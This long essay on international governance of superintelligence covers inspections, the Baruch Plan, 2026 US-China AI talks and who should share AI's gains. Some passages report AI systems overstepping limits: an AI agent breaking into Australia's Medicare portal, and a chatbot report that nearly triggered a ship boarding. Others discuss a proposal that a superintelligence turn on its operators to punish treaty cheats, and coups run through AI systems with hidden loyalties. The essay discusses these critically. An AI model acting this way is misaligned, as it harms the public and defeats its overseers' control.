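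Inspectors must also find a secret project before it finishes. If they have a 10% chance of discovering one each month, they will find 72% of projects that last a year but only 19% of those that last two months. Better algorithms help a cheater in two ways, because a forbidden run needs fewer chips and finishes sooner. Scher and Thiergart want checks that would make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month project would then take more than 25 years, and even mediocre inspectors would probably find it.

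Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Three independent checks that each catch 40% of violations would together catch 78%. But the checks may not be independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat whistleblowers, interviews and spies at the same time.

A realistic trial would measure these chances directly. Two governments could each let their own experts hide chip clusters of different sizes and secretly carry out forbidden training runs in declared data centres. The other side's inspectors would try to find them without knowing how many there were. An independent referee would record what the inspectors found, how long it took, how often they made false accusations and what secrets they learned. If inspectors found seven out of seven hidden runs, the two governments could be about 95% confident that the true detection rate for runs like those was above 65%, just enough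 for the first example. The second example would take about 100 successes in a row.

Such a trial should include sites with 1,000 and 10,000 H100s, where the evidence is weakest. The hiding teams should have help from their intelligence services. Britain and the United States could run the first trial, since neither would learn much that it could use against the other. Only a trial with China would show whether inspectors could work when the host distrusts them.

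Companies could test the checks on research sooner. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor, among other things, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic could test whether the evaluators notice an undeclared project by secretly asking a few employees to run one.

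## Would rival states agree, and keep the agreement?

Inspectors can count chips only in countries whose governments let them in. The United States and China matter most, and each would have to sign an agreement while it still hoped to build superintelligence first. The closest precedent is from 1946, when the United States alone had atomic bombs and offered to give them up on certain conditions.

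### The Baruch Plan

Scientists were the first to propose international control of nuclear weapons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate joint control before an arms race began. In March 1946 a group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, developed this idea into the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it the most detailed American proposal of the period.

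Oppenheimer's group thought inspections would not be enough, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own every uranium mine and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that the group wrongly believed could be made useless for weapons. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would be far ahead. Forethought's plan to keep half of a joint AI project's computing power outside the United States follows the same logic.

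Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. He made the plan harsher and friendlier to business, then presented it on 14 June 1946. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous facilities | The authority owns or manages them, while private companies mine and refine uranium. | States keep them and promise not to make bombs. |
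| First step | The authority surveys Soviet resources. | The United States destroys its bombs within three months. |
| Punishment | It is swift and certain, and could include atomic attack. | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws. |
| Veto in the Security Council | It does not apply to atomic matters. | It applies to everything. |

Each plan required the other side to act first. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners, although two of Roosevelt's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. The two superpowers' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to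 more than 10,000 by 1959.

#### Legends about the failure

The American offer to give up the bomb, which Stalin refused, was real but less generous than one popular version suggests, because its terms heavily protected the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal where its uranium and factories were at the start, while the United States would have given up little until the later stages and could have stopped before then. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

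Zaidi and Dafoe find that Oppenheimer's group sincerely believed its plan could work, and that even hard-headed officials supported international control for a time. This contradicts the opposite legend, that the whole exercise was propaganda. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came round to international control in late 1945 after noticing that the bomb was not winning him concessions from Moscow. But by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for the sake of appearances. The Soviet government was doing the same, and also wanted to learn about the American programme.

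The dispute over the veto gets more blame than it deserves. Baruch made the veto his main objection to the Soviet plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had little strategic value. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, and no voting rule could make that threat easier to carry out.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. The two governments wanted different things from it, had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. In February and March 1946 alone, a Soviet spy ring was exposed, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their deadline to leave and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than American,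 and that a single case can't show how likely failure was.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. That is true, but the order of the steps was a separate problem that was easier to fix.

#### Who goes first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side must make concessions that leave it 20 points worse off and the other side 30 points better off. Once both have finished, lasting peace is worth another 10 points to each. If one side makes all its concessions at once, the other can accept them and leave, which saves it 20 points and loses it only 10. If they take turns in ten equal steps, the second side has less reason to leave. Quitting at its last step would save it 2 points but lose it the 10 from peace. Quitting earlier would leave it even worse off, because it would also give up the other side's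 remaining concessions.

Much of an AI agreement could proceed in stages. The United States and China could each open one data centre to inspectors, then ten, then all of them. But a government can't reveal a secret training method in stages, and a state that expected its next model to give it lasting dominance would not mind losing the rest of the deal.

### Agreements that rivals did reach

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. They presented identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature the following year. Both wanted fewer nuclear powers, and the Soviet Union especially wanted to keep West Germany from becoming one. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The treaty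 is one reason the number stayed low, along with American guarantees to allies, the cost of a bomb and pressure from both superpowers.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier to agree on than an AI agreement would be, because the two superpowers were mainly restricting other states. In return, they promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 restricted the rivals themselves, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction and lived outside a missile factory in each country. The Soviet Union wanted to remove American missiles in Europe that could reach its territory within minutes. So a great power will give up more weapons than its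 rival, and admit its rival's inspectors, if it wants what it gets in return.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted 32 years, though the right to inspect expired in 2001, as the text provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the dispute was still unresolved five years later. China had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles of the kinds it banned. The Trump administration cited both the alleged Russian violation and China's missiles as reasons for leaving in 2019. An AI agreement would face similar dangers. A country could finish a secret project before a dispute over it was settled, and a third country could catch up while the first two held back.

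Neither treaty had a strong enforcer. The INF Treaty held mostly because each side could rebuild its missiles if the other did. That threat deters violations when rebuilding takes years and a small head start gives no advantage.

### Do treaties work?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered all the statistical evidence they could find on treaties' effects, to try to avoid choosing only treaties that support an argument. In Democracy Without Borders, Steven Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies. They then pooled the estimates from the 82 better studies into an overall one, a method called meta-analysis.

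*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* found that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not achieve their aims. Trade and finance treaties were the exception and consistently had their intended effects. The paper also found signs that enforcement mechanisms help, and Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise policymakers to include them.

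The finding counts against an AI treaty that consists of promises and annual meetings, but it is much weaker evidence about a pact between two superpowers. Statistical studies usually compare many countries that joined a treaty with many that did not, or the same countries before and after joining. The INF Treaty involved one pair of rivals, and there was no similar rivalry to compare it with. Human rights treaties, which have been studied heavily, also commit a government to treating its own citizens better, and other governments lose little if it breaks its word. In trade and arms control, a cheated partner has its own reasons to respond.

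Trade agreements may be the more useful precedent. A country that breaks one can lose access to a market within months, without a war. Robert Trager's scheme for certifying governments relies on this kind of penalty.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The leading powers showed little sign of wanting a treaty at last September's UN General Assembly. Trump rejected international control of AI, and neither the United States nor China backed the mostly European call for binding safety measures.

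China has its own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, called for in July 2025 and Xi Jinping promoted at a Pacific summit that autumn. China hoped to host it in Shanghai. As China first described it, the organisation would help countries, especially poorer ones, share AI and coordinate rules and standards, but it would not inspect developers or limit training. That makes it easy to join, but the current American government has reason enough to stay out, because the organisation would give China a central place in setting standards.

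The two powers have been more willing to talk. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what they agreed.

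| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it. | They agreed on its "establishment". |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term for the technology, but the Chinese text keeps the old one. The difference hardly matters while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it would matter in a treaty, where a limit on "super intelligence" could be read to cover even a spam filter, or only a machine far beyond human ability.

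Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which leaves open who decides what is a threat. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) calls this the main unsettled point, because China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

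#### A cargo ship and a chatbot

Huxiu connects the channel to a near miss. Citing CNN, it reports that in the spring of 2026 an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was unsound. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

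CNN published the story two days before the September talks, too late to have caused them. Officials may have known about the near miss for months, but neither government has linked it to the channel. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave different reasons in September, saying he wanted common procedures for runaway AI agents and for attacks by groups outside any government's control, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

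A hotline might not have helped with the ship, because officers planning a surprise boarding were unlikely to call Beijing to check their intelligence. A hotline would be more useful when an AI system has already broken into something and the victim can't tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Even then, it only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

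#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported beforehand that Bessent hoped to discuss warnings and compare ways of testing large models there. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he instead announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

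The pledge goes further than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. A human was already involved in the decision to board the cargo ship. Someone prevented a disaster by checking the evidence, and a rule that a person must approve an attack does not guarantee that anyone will check it.

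BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. It is less clear whether officials held the promised session of the dialogue. Bessent's account of the trip is about the leaders' own talks. Five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next session as due in November. Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

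That year, the two countries made one broad promise about weapons and set up a channel that may not yet have anyone to answer it. They did not agree to limit what either country can build.

### What would change the odds

Fear is the most obvious influence on whether states agree, but its effect depends on what they fear. In 1946 many people expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next war, but this did not bring agreement. The American and Soviet governments each mainly feared the bomb in the other's hands, which was a reason to want their own. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten its builder too. If leaders believed this, they would have a reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin lacked.

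Trump does not currently believe in the danger from AI itself. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the danger of a bomb is easy to grasp, while accidents with AI are subtler and can sound far-fetched. Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This fear of a rival leads to more racing.

A serious accident might persuade rival states to cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and by the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Soviet officials at first denied having offensive missiles in Cuba, but American photographs showed them. The cause of an AI accident could be much harder to prove. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American power grid, many Americans would call it an attack, and Congress might respond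 with sanctions. An accident that harmed its own country, or both countries at once, would be more likely to lead to cooperation.

#### A close contest

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clearly ahead. The Baruch Plan was close to a test of that idea. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and offered terms that protected it, and the Soviet Union chose to catch up. The superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and neither side would lock itself into inferiority by signing. China still uses a version of the argument that the weaker side should not accept limits. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller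 than the American and Russian ones.

The gap in AI is much narrower. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a ranking based on users' preferences. A lead of that size means users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time. The real gap may be larger, because the ranking leaves out unreleased models and doesn't measure how well models can automate research.

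In the 2013 race model, a narrow gap between rivals makes developers less careful. A narrow gap also helps diplomats, because neither side can expect to win easily or has to sign as the loser. An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach when a race without one would be most dangerous.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that parity between rivals is less stable in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate gains little from more warheads, so it can stop building them. AI has no obvious level beyond which more capability stops being useful, so each of two equal rivals might still hope that its next model would put it ahead.

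#### Chips and changes of government

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had said chip controls were not on the agenda for the September talks, according to Huxiu. Leaving chip controls out let the talks continue, but inspectors would count chips, and access to them is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer. If China learns to make enough good chips at home, the offer will lose its value. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the détente.

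A formal treaty would also be hard to get through American politics, since it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Even so, limits can hold without the Senate's approval. The Senate never approved the second treaty on long-range missiles, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, yet both countries kept roughly within its limits for years because each preferred them to a new build-up.

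The current administration rejects global governance of AI, so less international agreement is possible for now. Stan reports that it has also asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

### Could the machine punish the cheat?

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that a superintelligence could itself punish whoever broke an agreement in order to build it first. A government that did so might escape every human penalty, but it would still be subject to the system it built. Manheim wants governments and companies to declare now that nobody should profit from such treachery, and that any future superintelligence should take away more than the cheat gained. The declaration would be so widely known that the system would almost certainly learn of it in training.

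Manheim argues that this would deter a state from cheating, whatever kind of superintelligence it built. If the superintelligence shared broad human values, it would recognize the betrayal and refuse to reward it. If it didn't share them, building it would be a disaster for the cheating state as well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping an agreement is worth 50 to a government, cheating successfully is worth 100, and cheating is worth nothing if a superintelligence enforces the agreement. The government does better to keep the agreement if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 50%. If successful cheating would bring dominance worth 1,000, that chance has to be above 95%.

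The proposal is weakest against a superintelligence that simply obeys its owner. Manheim accepts that such a system is possible but thinks it would be too untrustworthy for most governments to want. Yet a government bent on dominance would try to build exactly that, and this possibility led Bostrom to separate the political problem from the control problem. Under the proposal, developers would also have to accept machines that would turn against their operators over a broken treaty, although much safety research aims to stop machines from doing so for any reason. But the declaration would require almost no resources and no inspectors, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives "at least marginally".

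### What would count as progress

Summits and declarations are poor evidence of progress because governments can take part in them without giving anything up. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin also jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but they did not commit to reducing their arsenals. These steps would require a government to give something up, and the later ones would require it to give up more.

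| Step | What it would cost |
|---|---|
| Both governments publish the same definition of an incident and name the offices that will answer the channel. | Each loses the freedom to decide case by case what to report. |
| One government reports a dangerous failure of its own country's AI before the other could have discovered it. | It reveals a weakness and may embarrass a leading company. |
| Each lets the other's inspectors try out their methods at one large data centre. | It exposes some secrets, though far fewer than full inspection would. |
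| Both suspend their largest training runs for a few weeks and let the other check. | Each gives up time in the race and risks being cheated. |
| The arrangement continues through a serious quarrel over chips or Taiwan. | Each gives up an easy way to punish the other. |

Trump and Xi could take the first step at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again. It requires no new technology or Senate vote.

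## Who should hold the power and share the gains?

An agreement between the United States and China could bind both leading countries, but nearly four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere and never gave either government the authority to decide for them. They would share the danger if the two governments let developers build superintelligence, and they would miss any cures it might have found if the governments stopped it.

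No proposal for superintelligence will win the consent of all eight billion people. A patient with a fatal illness might oppose a ban, for example, while a healthy parent might refuse a launch. Without unanimous consent to settle the matter, anyone who wants to decide for everybody needs a weaker justification, perhaps that the people at risk will share in the gains or that they had a fair say.

The people now making decisions about AI have little claim to make them for everyone else. Sam Altman recently said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's agency. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The same objection applies to a chief executive who wants to slow down. After Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should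 Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown that held every company at its present level would preserve Anthropic's lead.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejects a slowdown, so even citizens of the leading country are not getting what most of them ask for. But the polls used different wording and don't show how much people would give up for a slower pace, and Americans are only about 4% of the people affected.

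### A promise to all of humanity

In 2014, Bostrom suggested an early commitment to the common good principle. Under this principle, as *Superintelligence 28* records it, people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals".

Bostrom's book described a "windfall clause" that would still allow ordinary profits. A company's shareholders might keep everything up to, say, $1 trillion a year, and all of humanity would share the rest equally. A company that earned $3 trillion in a year would owe $2 trillion, or about $250 for each of eight billion people. That is almost three months' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

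Such a promise costs nothing today, because no company earns anything like $1 trillion a year, so it is little guide to what a company would do later. One member of the reading group expected everybody to support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, after which the winner would not share with rivals. The only remedy that reader saw was to tie the parties together so early and so tightly that none of them could break away. OpenAI made a similar promise to humanity in its 2018 charter, but gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce it.

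The principle also leaves open who judges what benefits people. A developer could decide that without consulting anyone and still believe it had kept its word.

### Directions from many starting points

Bostrom and colleagues tried to be more specific without choosing a moral theory. They used an idea from mathematics called a vector field, which is a map with an arrow at every point, like a wind map. Each point represents a moral or political outlook, and its arrow shows how the prospect of superintelligence should change the policies of someone who holds that outlook. A libertarian and a socialist may disagree widely about basic incomes, for example, but if both arrows point towards more generous ones, the two can agree on the direction of change.

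This method produced three aims for the distribution of wealth and power. Everybody alive at the transition should get some share of the benefit. Any value that takes very few resources to satisfy, and that few people oppose, should get those resources. The transition should not disrupt the existing order more than necessary.

Bostrom and colleagues call the second aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a tiny positive number. In their example, 5% of world output is enough to give everyone $40,000 a year. With the 2018 population, that would take a world economy of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or roughly six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the economy could double every year or even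 every month after human-level machine intelligence.

In a world that rich, the important thing is to avoid a ruler who gives nothing. Suppose 0.1% of output would give everyone a good life. One plan is certain to give 0.1%, while another has an even chance of giving 10% or nothing. The second plan gives 50 times as much on average, but epsilon-magnanimity favours the first because it never leaves everyone else with nothing.

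Continuity is meant to guard against two kinds of upheaval. Wealth and power could become more concentrated, because machines that replace workers shift income from wages to the owners of capital, and automated policing lets a regime survive without public support. Who is rich and powerful could also change, which Bostrom and colleagues call permutation. They accept, however, that if people swapped positions at random, people who are now poor would gain on average. Someone who considers the present distribution unjust also has less reason to protect it.

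#### How to decide when machines can persuade anyone

Bostrom and colleagues want governance to be wise, technically informed, able to act quickly, and ready to revise old norms. One such norm is that a person's consent usually makes acceptable a deal that would otherwise be theft. But if an AI could talk almost anybody into almost anything, consent would be poor evidence that a deal was fair. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a capable AI adviser or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal.

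They also question the reasons for letting people take part in politics. Voters contribute information, and their votes help protect their interests. A superintelligence might already have the information and be able to infer people's preferences without asking. In that case, participation would mainly be valuable for its own sake. This holds only if whoever controls the system wants other people's preferences to count, which nobody can take for granted. A vote also gives people a way to remove a ruler who ignores them.

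The method gives directions but no distances. Fast decisions and broad participation often conflict, and the paper has no rate of exchange between them.

### What the girl in Azerbaijan is owed

To explain why everyone should benefit, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk from a project on another continent, so in fairness she should also share any gains.

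Suppose, with invented numbers, that her life now is worth 100 to her and that the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If success would not improve her life, the project lowers its expected value to 90. For her to be no worse off on average, success has to raise the value of her life to about 111. The required value is 200 at a 50% risk and 1,000 at a 90% risk.

An investor's life might also be worth 100, but success might be worth 1,000 to the investor, who would then do better on average by going ahead at any risk below 90%. If sharing the gains reduced the value of success to 200, that threshold would fall to 50%. Sharing therefore compensates the girl and makes the investor more careful.

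Compensation of this kind has limits. Money may easily double the value of a very poor person's life, but it may do little for someone who is already comfortable and content. People are also paid only if the project succeeds. Partly for this reason, Bostrom and colleagues propose the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people for the risk itself, since people killed in a catastrophe can't be paid afterwards.

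They warn against applying the principle too widely, because charging a project for the harm it does to others without rewarding it for the good can create worse incentives than having no rule. For example, a vaccine maker might stop making vaccines if it had to pay for every side effect but earned nothing from the people its vaccine protected indirectly.

A gamble can also have fair odds without having the permission of the people it affects. Someone who takes a neighbour's savings to a casino without asking has done wrong, even if the odds are excellent and the neighbour gets all the winnings. The girl can reasonably want a say in the decision as well as a share of the gains.

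### A say for the people affected

Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Taken literally, this would give everyone a vote on almost everything. Brazilians, for example, could vote on American interest rates, because those rates affect borrowers in Brazil. A more workable version covers only decisions that expose people to grave dangers they cannot avoid, so it would apply to building superintelligence but not to setting the price of a chatbot.

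Under this version, a country without a frontier developer has grounds to demand prompt notice of dangerous incidents, a say in how much risk is too much, and some way to object before a developer passes that point. Australia, for example, did not learn promptly that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. The country would have no claim to run the companies or read their code.

#### Four ways to share out votes

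These demands require some way of weighing one country's view against another's, and the usual rules give very different results. The investment figures follow Forethought's plan for a joint project, and assume that every country qualifies for its free shares and that India and Azerbaijan buy no more.

| Rule | United States | India | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
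| Votes by population | 4% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Votes by investment | 52% | About 1% | About 0.03% |
| A random assembly of 1,000 people | About 42 members | About 178 members | About 1 member |

Equal votes for states protect small countries, but the 97 smallest UN members, which have less than 4% of the world's people, could outvote the rest. Great powers have never let such a majority bind them on security.

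Allocating votes by population treats people more equally, and would give the seven most populous countries just over half of the votes. But governments would presumably cast them, so the Chinese Communist Party would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot remove it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if societies one day gave votes to digital minds, anyone with enough computers could copy a supporter a million times. Societies would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying or let the rich buy elections. One solution is to make each new mind share the vote of the mind that created it, so that copying brings no extra power.

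Allocating votes by investment is the approach most likely to attract the countries that can build superintelligence, as it attracted the United States to Intelsat. But it gives almost no power to people whose only stake is their exposure to the danger.

The default can matter more than any of these rules, so whoever writes it can settle much of the decision before the vote. Suppose 55% of the votes favour building superintelligence, 45% oppose it, and a decision either way needs two-thirds. Neither side has enough votes, so nobody may build if the law requires approval first, but everyone may build if the law allows it until voters forbid it.

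### An assembly chosen by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, would bypass governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the AI race to the stag hunt, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable in which hunters give up a stag to chase hares because each doubts that the others will stay. Katzke and Futerman describe the same kind of trust dilemma. Landemore and Tang conclude that the world needs assurance more than a single world power.

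Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness all sides trust. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, explains how the world might reach a global assembly in three stages:

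1. AI companies use their own products to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. This could produce a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly convened by the UN approves, changes or replaces the result.

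Parts of this have worked on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and its answers were less biased in some areas than the standard model's. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. A global citizens' assembly may provide a better test. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting one up, with climate as its initial focus.

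The first stage is the weakest. Landemore concedes that people who use AI products may not represent humanity, and that models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But women in some democracies waited more than a century for that correction, and a mistake about superintelligence may leave no time to fix it. Super-persuaders are also a danger here, because the companies whose future is under discussion would supply the AI that asks the questions and summarises the answers.

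*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, questions the emphasis on temporary assemblies and argues that researchers should study enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unlike an assembly that disbands after some months, a lasting movement or party can punish a government that ignores it.

Landemore's plan would not legally bind anyone. She compares its likely force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. She would add material penalties for those who refuse to take part, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for buying chips. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further by combining a Global AI Assembly with public ownership stakes in the most powerful companies, which would give the public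 votes that company law recognises.

Randomly selected citizens are well placed to judge how much danger a given benefit is worth, because that is a question of values and they have no shares to protect. They can't tell whether someone is hiding a training run in a data centre, so a citizens' assembly would have to rely on inspectors, though it might appoint them and publish what they find. The assembly would also be too slow to respond to an emergency, but it could agree in advance what officials may do and review their conduct afterwards.

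### A ruler without rivals

All these schemes assume that a global authority would stay answerable to somebody. Bryan Caplan, an American economist, thinks the authority could itself become a catastrophe. He argued this in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited, and summarised the argument for Econlib (2005).

Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's within 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its rule after Mao's death. Caplan concludes that such a regime lasts only if it can find successors who believe in it. But a regime with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from those rivals or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could keep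 its officials ignorant without the danger of falling behind.

He therefore saw danger in any technology that solves the problem of succession and in any movement towards world government. An obedient superintelligence might solve the succession problem completely, either by keeping a ruler alive for centuries or by continuing to enforce the ruler's wishes after his death.

In the published chapter, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He would raise the figure to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number did not fall at all. He calls these figures guesses, but they explain his fear that exaggerated warnings of doom could lead people to accept something worse.

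A world government would be hard to escape even if it were not totalitarian. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, points out that people can sometimes "vote with their feet" against a bad national government by leaving, but could not leave a world government. He also expects voters to know even less about a world government than they know about their national one.

#### Coups without soldiers

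In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could seize power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, an attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Machines that replace soldiers and officials would remove the protection that comes from people being able to refuse.

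Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. One that needs 20 people and many obedient machines has an 82% chance.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company leader could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everybody, including systems a government later buys for its army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking and military planning. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the most powerful systems.

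Sole access is especially dangerous in a joint project with a legal monopoly, because nobody outside the project has comparable systems with which to resist it. An inspectorate poses less of this danger because it does not need to own a powerful model.

### Keeping a global authority small

Supporters of global institutions can answer Caplan by proposing an institution with very little power. A body that could only inspect the largest data centres and order a training run to stop would have no army, collect no taxes and leave every national government in place, so dissidents could still flee from one country to another.

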